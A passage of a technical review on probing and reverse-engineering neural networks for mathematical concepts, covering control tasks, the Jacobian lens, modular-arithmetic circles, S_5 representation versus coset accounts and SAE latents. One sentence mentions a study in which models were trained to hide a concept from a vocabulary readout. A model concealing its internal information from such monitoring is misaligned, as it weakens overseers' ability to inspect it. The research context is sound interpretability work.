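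If passages about the closed disc appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by memorizing that example. The test set should therefore use different spaces from the training set, and preferably draw on different books and definitions of compactness.

Even then, the probe may succeed by detecting the word "compact" rather than the property. Textbooks usually use the word when they discuss a compact space, so detecting it is enough to classify most passages correctly. Adding car reviews that mention "compact" cars as negative examples would not help much, because the probe could learn to recognise the mathematical sense of the word without learning which spaces are compact.

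The probe can also use subject area as a cue. If the non-compact examples come mostly from algebra books, it can learn to tell algebra from topology instead of compact from non-compact. That signal is probably strong, since *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao et al., 2026) found that models built for text search tend to group mathematical statements by the vocabulary of their subfield. Notation can be a misleading cue too, because closed sets are often described with ≤ and open sets with <.

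A classifier can score well using only cues like these. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probes for whether a model will follow its system instructions or its user when the two conflict. A classifier that saw no activations, only the type of instruction, the styles of the two messages and the direction of the conflict, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A probe's score is informative only if it beats a baseline of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which probes for how demanding a question is, compares its probes with a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes did better, but the paper cautions that this does not show that the model uses the information they detect.

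### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For comparison they built a control task in which every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always have tag 17. The random tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

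selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the more complex one could learn nearly any labelling. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

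*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective method compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

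A more serious problem for compactness is that a probe can have high selectivity even if it detects only the word "compact". Suppose the researcher gives each space a random label and uses it in every passage about that space. The probe will do badly on the random labels and well on the real ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. This is too generous, because selectivity guards against probes that memorise labels but not against probes that rely on a cue correlated with the real labels.

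However, a control can target a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains a control probe on the shuffled labels. It measures both probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. For a compactness probe, one could shuffle the labels among passages that contain the word "compact", and separately among those that don't. The control probe could then learn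 only the association between the word and the label.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a test set has 500 passages about compact spaces and 500 about non-compact ones. The word "compact" occurs in 450 of the passages about compact spaces and in 50 of the others, in phrases such as "this interval is not compact". The rule "answer yes if the word occurs" classifies 450 + 450 = 900 passages correctly, or 90 per cent. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but ignores word order, scores 92 per cent. Probes on two language models, A and B, both score 96 per cent. A researcher then collects 400 more passages, half of them about compact spaces, in which the word never occurs.

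| Classifier | Ordinary test (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) | Word never occurs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 92 | – | – | 54 |
| Probe on model A | 96 | 61 | 35 | 57 |
| Probe on model B | 96 | 61 | 35 | 84 |

Only the last column separates the two models. The probe on model A mostly detected the word. Model A might still have a direction for compactness, since the probe could fit the training passages using the word alone.

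The comparison makes model B look better than it should, because the bag-of-words classifier learned to rely mostly on the word "compact". If the researcher retrains the classifier on passages without that word, it can learn that "closed", "bounded" and "subcover" go with compact spaces, and its accuracy might reach 78%. Model B would then lead by 6 points. With 400 passages, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead would be only modest evidence that model B's activations encode more than vocabulary.

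A stricter test would use sets whose compactness can't be predicted from any single word. For example, it could include four subsets of the interval [−2, 2]: the points with |x| ≤ 1, the points with |x| < 1, and the complement of each within the interval. The set |x| ≤ 1 and the complement of |x| < 1 are compact, and the other two are not. Neither the inequality symbol nor the word "complement" predicts the answer on its own, and no weighted sum of word counts can classify more than three of the four correctly. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the model must have combined the two pieces of information. However, all four sets are bounded, so the model may have computed only whether each set is closed. The test would need unbounded sets as well.

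### What researchers have probed instead

Recent probing work in mathematics has mostly concerned numbers or the state of a solution. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reads numerical quantities from the activation at the equals sign of three-digit additions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) also studies arithmetic, and distinguishes what a probe can decode from what the model uses. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports probes that classify states of the reasoning process, not mathematical concepts, with an AUROC near 1 at most layers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

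*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) comes a little closer to probing for mathematical concepts. It uses probes for whether a mathematical problem has a solution and separate probes for what the model says about its solvability. Both usually work best in the middle-to-late layers. But solvability is a property of the whole problem, so a probe could detect it even if the activations had no direction for the concepts the problem involves.

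One result suggests that advanced material may be harder for probes to read. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a non-linear probe of truthfulness on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy but 0.61 for abstract algebra. The model is small and dates from 2024, so it may simply have learned little algebra.

### Small algebraic worlds

Small networks allow a cleaner test because a researcher can list every possible input. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks only to predict the operation of a finite group, then looked for group-theory concepts that the training data did not label.

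A group is a set with an operation ⋆ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation is associative, an identity element e satisfies e ⋆ g = g ⋆ e = g for every g, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give e. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The study used seven cyclic groups, which work like clocks with 64 to 512 hours. It also used the symmetric groups S_4, S_5 and S_6, which consist of the rearrangements of four, five and six objects. The remaining five were dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Only the cyclic groups are commutative, meaning that g ⋆ h always equals h ⋆ g.

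Some of the networks were transformers, the kind behind language models. They took g, h and an equals sign as three tokens and predicted the answer at the last one. The others were multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that took both elements as one long vector. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 9 comes after 8. C_100, the clock with 100 hours, has 10,000 possible pairs. The transformers trained on 80 per cent of them and were tested on the rest.

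Kvinge and colleagues looked for commutativity by measuring how often a network gives the same answer to a pair of numbers and its reverse. A lookup table with every answer right would score 100 per cent, so they compared this rate with how often the network gives the same answer to two different pairs with the same correct result, such as 30 + 40 and 65 + 5. Both rates were high at the start of training, because an untrained network tends to give the same answer to everything. Both then fell and climbed back towards 100 per cent, but the rate for reversed pairs fell less and recovered sooner. The activations for reversed pairs were also more alike than those for other pairs with equal results.

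In another test, the researchers removed all pairs containing one element from the training data. When tested on those pairs, the networks still gave the same answer in both orders more often than independent guessing would (1 time in 100 for C_100). Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

As the study acknowledges, a transformer starts from nearly the same two vectors whichever element comes first, which may partly explain why the activations for g ⋆ h and h ⋆ g are similar. Transformers trained on S_5, where order matters, would be a good control. If reversed pairs were just as similar there, the similarity would have little to do with commutativity. But the study analyses commutativity only in the cyclic groups.

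The search for the identity element failed. Accuracy on pairs containing e followed overall accuracy, and the networks never seemed to suddenly learn the identity rule. In C_100, only 199 of the 10,000 pairs contain e, so a special rule would help them little. No network could reliably predict that e ⋆ g = g for an element g that it had never received in training.

That last test may be impossible to pass. In a standard network, g as an input and g as an answer have separate weights, and if g never occurs as an input, training does nothing to connect them. A person finds the question trivial because the same letter appears on both sides. Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks lack the concept or the tests cannot detect it, and they could not think of a pattern in the activations that would correspond to the concept. An earlier study of GPT-2, *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large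 Language Models* (2024), claims that the model learned the identity, but the group it used had only five elements.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations to predict whether both elements of a pair lay in a given subgroup, which is a subset that is a group in its own right. On a clock with six hours, {0, 2, 4} is a subgroup, while {0, 1, 4} is not, because 1 + 4 = 5 falls outside it. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a random subset of the same size. This control is well chosen because it removes the algebraic structure while keeping the number of elements and the share of positive labels the same.

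They tried subgroups of 50 and 20 elements in C_100, the rotations in two dihedral groups, and the 60 rearrangements in S_5 that take an even number of swaps. Probes generally did substantially better on the subgroups than on the random subsets, especially in later layers. In the early layers of a multilayer perceptron, probes can easily read any subset because the input still identifies each element separately.

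The results varied widely between training runs. Some networks predicted the operation very accurately but had probe scores near chance. In transformers trained on S_5, probes could detect the even permutations when the model took more than 100 epochs to converge, but not when it took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training leads to cleaner solutions.

So two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can differ in whether a probe can read a concept from their activations. If the same is true of language models, a probe for compactness could fail on a model that writes correct proofs about compact spaces, and the failure would not show that the model lacks the concept. The result may not extend to research-level concepts in language models, because these networks were trained on one operation and no text, and subgroups are undergraduate material. The study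 also did not intervene on the activations, so the networks may not use the subgroup information, although researchers who reverse-engineered similar networks did find group theory in the algorithms those networks had learned.

### The Jacobian lens

Most of the difficulties with a probe for compactness come from the labels that any probe needs. The Jacobian lens uses the model's vocabulary instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the lens in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each token, the lens finds a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

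Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t. A small change in one of its entries slightly changes the final layer's activation at t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t lists the rates of change for one text. Averaging over positions and over a thousand texts gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the general tendency. To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual output step:

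lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U, which has one row per token, gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words.

As a made-up example, let h_ℓ = (0, 1), let the rows of W_U for "compact" and "open" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose J_ℓ maps h_ℓ to (0.9, 0.1). If we ignore the rescaling, "compact" scores 0.9 and "open" scores 0.1. The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly to h_ℓ, so "compact" scores 0 and "open" scores 1. The logit lens relies on each word having the same direction in every layer, which is a reasonable approximation only in late layers.

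The lens can show intermediate steps of a calculation that the model never writes down. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. At a word in the middle of the sentence, the lens returned "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still. They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 came only in the final layers. Interventions on the activations confirmed that the calculation depends on these layers in this order.

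Gurnee and colleagues also replaced one concept with another by swapping an activation's components along two lens directions. Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but it answered 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small integers in a way the lens misses entirely, or its working representation of them does not line up with the directions for the number words.

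In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe extensions to longer words and phrases. It matters for mathematics because, although "compact" is common enough to be one token in many vocabularies, "sequentially compact" and "proof by induction" take more than one, and a tokenizer may well split a rare word like "homology".

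### Saying "compact" and having the concept

Suppose a proof never uses the word "compact", but the lens ranks that word first at the line where the argument takes the smallest of finitely many radii. This would be better evidence that the model represents the concept than a probe's success on passages full of the word. In Brandom's terms, the readout would be evidence about the circumstances for applying the concept, since the model would be inclined towards the word where it fits, but it would not test the consequences of applying it.

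Association alone could also produce it. When Sonnet had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". "Compact" might appear in the same way on any page about topology. Comparing the two discs is a simple check. If more than association is involved, "compact" should rank much higher for the disc with its edge than for the one without.

A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whether it had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named, and the famous author it chose for that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

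A model can also use a concept that the readout doesn't show. In one case, the model continued a passage with the past-tense verb it called for, although "past" never appeared in the readout. A model might likewise extract a finite subcover automatically, without becoming more likely to say "compact". The lens directions active at any one time account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, so the rest could hold information that the lens misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports such a case, in which linear probes could identify a concept that researchers had trained models to hide, even when a vocabulary readout could not.

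Models can use mathematical terms fluently but drop the conditions attached to them. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to restate results in the language of a neighbouring field, such as turning statements about vector spaces into statements about modules, which allow more general systems of scalars. Every vector space has a basis but not every module does, so a restatement of that result must specify that the scalars form a field. When the models moved to the more general language, 60.6 per cent of their rewrites covered more objects than the original. Some of these wider statements are still true, and the study examined only the models' output. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model understands a concept because it uses the vocabulary well.

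The swap experiment could be adapted to test whether a model uses a concept's direction to draw inferences. In a passage that establishes that a space is compact, a researcher could replace the direction for "compact" with the one for "complete" and see whether the model still concludes that every continuous real-valued function on the space attains a maximum. Completeness doesn't guarantee this, since the real line is complete and the function f(x) = x has no maximum on it. If the model stopped drawing that conclusion but still drew the ones that follow from completeness, it would be relying partly on the direction for "compact" to reason about compactness.

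Written proofs complicate such a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions at each position, Sonnet's performance on GSM8K fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They infer that writing the steps down reduces how much the model has to hold internally. In a long proof, the model may therefore often reread the hypothesis that a space is compact from the text, and its activations may represent that hypothesis only at the few steps that need it.

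## What form do concepts take in small networks that have been reverse-engineered?

Researchers reverse-engineer a network to find out how it uses the information a probe detects. This means working out from the network's weights the algorithm that produces its answers. They have done this mainly for small networks trained on a single mathematical operation, like the ones Kvinge and colleagues probed. These networks show more clearly than any language model what form a learned mathematical concept can take, and that form is often not a single direction.

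### Addition on a circle

Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 "modulo 12". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to learn to answer nearly all the others correctly.

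A small network trained on modular addition learned to place the numbers on circles and add them by rotation. Adding 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The sum is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

A network has no angles to add, only coordinates. The coordinates of an hour are the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. Two formulas from school trigonometry combine them:

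cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, so the answer is again 3.

This method needs both coordinates because the cosine alone can't distinguish 7 from 5 and the sine alone can't distinguish 7 from 11. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts the circle with a single direction, along which a network could in principle store the numbers like the marks on a slide rule. But then 11 and 0 would be at opposite ends of the line even though they are an hour apart, and the network would need an extra step to subtract 12.

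To choose its output, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and a + b, which is largest when they coincide. With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, on which moving from one number to the next takes 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 × 14/113 = 112/113, which is almost a full turn. But if all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

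Nanda and colleagues looked for ten directions in the activations of the network's hidden layer, one for each coordinate of the five circles. Keeping only the part of each activation along those directions halved the network's error, and removing that part made the network do worse than guessing. This small network therefore isolates the sum of two numbers and uses it, but the sum occupies ten dimensions rather than one.

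However, they located the sum, not the operation of addition. The network represents the number 3 as a point on each circle, and its weights carry out addition on two such points. Homology is also an operation, so a model could compute with it without containing a direction that represents it.

Whether a concept looks localized can also depend on how a researcher describes it. Earlier analyses of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had found a mixture of all the frequencies instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to arranging the numbers around circles in an order that suits addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply them, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵ = 5, which equals 12 modulo 7. If one arranges the numbers around the circle in the order of these powers, multiplication becomes rotation,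 and the network turns out to use only a few frequencies. Without the reordering, a researcher could easily have concluded that the network had no localized form of multiplication, and for a research-level concept, nobody may know the right order to try.

### Circles in language models

The circle of weekdays in language models comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first needed a way to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that happen to appear together. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active at the same time, like breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts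 the other (if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0), however the axes are rotated.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to splitting. They grouped similar SAE directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for groups that were hard to split in either way. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century formed circles, and their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

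To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

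These results support the claim that the two larger models use the circle, but not that they use it for modular addition in general. Both models did no better than chance on plain prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", although this is the same problem as counting weekdays. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a representation that suits a task and still fail at the task. Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they do not know whether few exist or their method misses them.

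### Representations or cosets?

Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so they can't model S_5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, where order matters. The task is to predict the result of doing one rearrangement after another. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a study of this task, uses 40 per cent of them for training and the other 8,640 for testing. Three teams reverse-engineered networks with one hidden layer that had learned the task perfectly or almost perfectly, and each team described a different algorithm.

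In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks generalise the circle method by using group representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the clock, these can be the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate the plane, whose entries are the sines and cosines in the formulas above. S_5 has several representations that can't be broken into smaller ones, including the sign representation, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

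On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. If c = ab, this matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace.

The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. The embedding tables used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of the standard matrix plus the single entry of the sign.

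Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. If H is a subgroup, combining one fixed element with every member of H gives a coset of H. For example, the 24 rearrangements that leave the last object in place form a subgroup, and each of its cosets consists of the 24 rearrangements that send the last object to one particular place.

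In their account, a neuron tests whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, move the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first moves it to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place m′ to place 5. The object reaches place 5 exactly when m = m′. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5 and subtracts the value for m from the value for m′. The result is 0 when m = m′. If m is 4 and m′ is 2, it is 2 − (−2) = 4. If m is 2 and m′ is 4, it is −4, which the ReLU replaces with 0, so the neuron doesn't detect this mismatch. A second neuron with the signs reversed does. Both neurons output 0 for a match, and one of them is active for any mismatch, so the pair rules out wrong answers. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and their results identify the combined rearrangement.

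Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks for S_5 and 100 for S_6. More than 99 per cent of the neurons had values that clustered by coset, and in most of these neurons the values hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that did not cluster this way left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S_5 networks. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the 1s and −1s of the sign representation. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron detect mismatches in both directions. This reduced the networks' error, as one would expect if they use cosets, though the representation account does not predict it.

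The two accounts could fit much of the same evidence because they predict nearly the same output scores. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place. It follows that a candidate's score is one less than the number of places in which it agrees with the right answer. Each agreement is also a coset that the two share. Suppose the right answer turns ABCDE into BACDE:

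| Candidate | Cosets shared with BACDE | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 5 | 4 |
| BACED | 3 | 2 |
| BDACE | 2 | 1 |
| CBAED | 0 | −1 |

A network that counts shared cosets and one that computes traces therefore rank the candidates identically, and can be told apart only by examining their internal computations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but that neither had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The representation account does not explain how the network performs the multiplication step. The coset account allows many choices of values and output weights, some of which would work badly, and omits the offset that the network adds to its output.

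Wu and colleagues describe the neurons using sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only permute. For example, each element of the group of rearrangements of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which permutes the three corners. For S_5 and the standard representation, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions take the place of the corners. A neuron's value for a rearrangement g measures how far one of these vectors extends along a fixed direction after ρ(g) moves it. That value is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also the same for every rearrangement that sends the vector to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron with both properties must have this form.

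Their account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned the other representation of S_5 with 4 × 4 matrices much less often than the standard one. The smallest set of corners for that representation has ten members instead of five. The algorithm needs a neuron for each pair of corners, so it takes 100 neurons instead of 25.

### A provable bound on accuracy

To test how complete an explanation is, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof about the network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the lead of its score for the right answer over every other score. They also calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. Because of the symmetry in their explanation, a single run of the idealised network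 gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should therefore guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_5. For 45 of them, their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and checking this guarantee took about a third as long as a full check. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and on inspection many of those networks did depart from the explanation. The coset account never gave a guarantee above zero. This is only weak evidence against the coset account, because they had to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a bound, and they acknowledge that a different choice might have done better.

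They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and the results again seemed to support that account. When an intervention has the result an explanation predicts, this is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong explanation may predict the same result. The same is true of steering and ablation in language models.

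### One set of weights, several descriptions

The choice between these descriptions of the S_5 networks is not arbitrary, because they have different consequences, such as what happens when the absolute value replaces the ReLU. Benacerraf's two boys, by contrast, could not settle whether 3 is a member of 17, because nothing in arithmetic depends on it. But a description can be true of nearly every neuron and still leave out how the network works. A fair answer to whether these networks have the concept of a coset is that their neurons respond to cosets and that the networks' designers did not build in that response. The same neurons also respond to the entries of matrices.

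The form can also vary between networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points used different representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts similar results for modular addition, where simple perceptrons used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, transformers used far fewer, and changing the training settings could change the mechanism.

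A language model's representation of compactness could likewise fit both a description in terms of open covers and one in terms of convergent subsequences. Finding that it fits the first would not rule out the second, and another model's representation might fit neither.

### Learning mathematics from small networks

If a network's internals reflect real mathematical structure, mathematicians should be able to learn something from them. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, using an infinite group, the symmetries of a tiling of the plane by equilateral triangles. Three reflections, a, b and c, generate the group, so every symmetry can be written as a word in these letters. Doing the same reflection twice has no effect, and aba is the same symmetry as bab, and likewise for the other pairs of letters. One symmetry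 can therefore have several shortest words. The task was to predict which letters can come first, or last, in a shortest word for a given symmetry.

The letters that can come last may depend on something far back in the word. For example, replacing aba with bab in abacb gives babcb, and then replacing bcb with cbc gives bacbc, which ends in c. The second-last letter of abacb can thus come last, because of a repeated letter at the start. The transformer had one attention layer, which brings information from earlier positions to the current one. On this task, its attention from the last letter favoured every second position, which led the researchers to conjecture, and then prove, that the second-last letter can come last exactly when the same letter occurs at two successive positions in that series. When the transformer predicted first letters, its attention concentrated on the beginning of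 the word. The researchers proved that the first six letters are enough for this task, provided the word is the alphabetically first of the shortest equivalent words.

Grigsby and colleagues could not find either result in print, but they think experts probably knew both already. The network only helped them decide where to look. An attention pattern shows which positions a network draws on, but not what it computes from them, and the study did not reverse-engineer that computation.

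*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that automates this kind of work on research-level questions. A language-model agent generates examples, trains a small model on them, examines the model's internals, and uses what it finds to form conjectures, which it then tries to prove or refute. One subject was Schubert structure constants, which count the solutions to certain geometric problems, such as how many lines pass through given points. Mathematicians still have no general rule that explains these constants as counts of simple combinatorial objects. Each constant depends on three permutations. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer to choose two adjacent values to swap in the second permutation so that the resulting constant is positive.

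The researchers then tested whether looking inside this transformer helps to find a rule for the choice. Two agents each had an hour, the same tools and the same record of the transformer's outputs. One agent also saw how each prediction changed when the researchers replaced an attention head's output on one example with its output on a paired example. (An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer.) Each agent wrote a mathematical rule, which the researchers tested on 249 new pairs of examples. The rule based on outputs alone was right for both examples in 174 pairs, and the rule that also drew on interventions was right for both in 214. The second rule succeeded on 46 pairs where the first failed, and failed on 6 where the first succeeded.

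The gain is substantial, but each condition had only one session, and two sessions with identical information might also have produced rules of different quality. A better rule also does not mean that the agent extracted it from the transformer. Both rules relied on inequalities from the mathematical literature, and the interventions may only have helped the agent choose what to add to them.

The same experiment gives some direct evidence about localization. Replacing the outputs of four selected heads, out of the transformer's 96, shifted its choices nearly four times as much as replacing those of matched random sets. The transformer solved 248 of the 249 pairs when intact, 215 with those four heads switched off, and 80 with only those four left on. The four heads therefore matter, but the ability to make the right choice is not confined to them. The researchers also trained an SAE on the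 transformer and looked for the latent that best predicted whether a constant was zero. Its AUROC was 0.9854, compared with 0.9855 for the best of the same number of random directions.

### Small models, finite objects, exact tasks

None of these researchers looked for a research-level concept in a language model, and much of their success depended on conditions that do not hold for language models. Stander and colleagues found their project difficult even though they could run their networks on every possible input and already knew the relevant group theory. Nanda and colleagues stress that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to one task in small networks. Wu and colleagues claim to understand about half of their networks, which each have a single hidden layer.

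A researcher can list all 14,400 pairs of elements of S_5, which is impossible for compact spaces. Grigsby and colleagues studied an infinite group, but their experiments used only words of at most 36 letters. Each question in these tasks also has a definite answer that software can check, whereas a proof about compact spaces can continue correctly in many ways.

A network trained on one operation can devote all its capacity to it, and training repeats the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Text about compactness makes up a tiny part of a language model's training data. The conditions that produced five clean circles for addition modulo 113 may not exist for compactness, and if a language model does represent the concept, its representation could be much less tidy.

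## Do sparse autoencoders contain features for advanced mathematics?

Published SAE dictionaries contain some mathematical latents, and anyone can search for them because SAEs need no labels. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, lists one for Lie groups and Lie algebras in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. A Lie group is a group whose elements vary continuously, such as the rotations of a sphere. In that example, the Lie algebra describes infinitesimally small rotations.

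The label is weak evidence that the latent represents these concepts. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote it, and readers can't check it because the entry gives no passages on which the latent is active. The other details in the entry suggest that the latent responds to particular words instead. The tokens it promotes most strongly include "gebra", which completes "algebra", and "forms", while the rest are fragments of unusual characters. The latent is active on 0.114 per cent of tokens, or about one in 880, which is far more often than Lie groups are likely to come up, even in a collection that includes many scientific papers. It is also in the model's second layer, and Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Geometry of Concepts* that many latents in the early layers of another model, Gemma-2-2B, correspond to a single token.

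The best guess for now is that the latent tracks vocabulary rather than the concept, but this evidence is inconclusive. For example, the list of promoted tokens comes from applying the logit lens to the latent's direction, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers. Testing the latent on two kinds of passage would help settle the question. If it tracks the concept, it should be active on a description of the rotations of a sphere that avoids algebraic vocabulary, and inactive on a page of school algebra.

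### A region for mathematics and code

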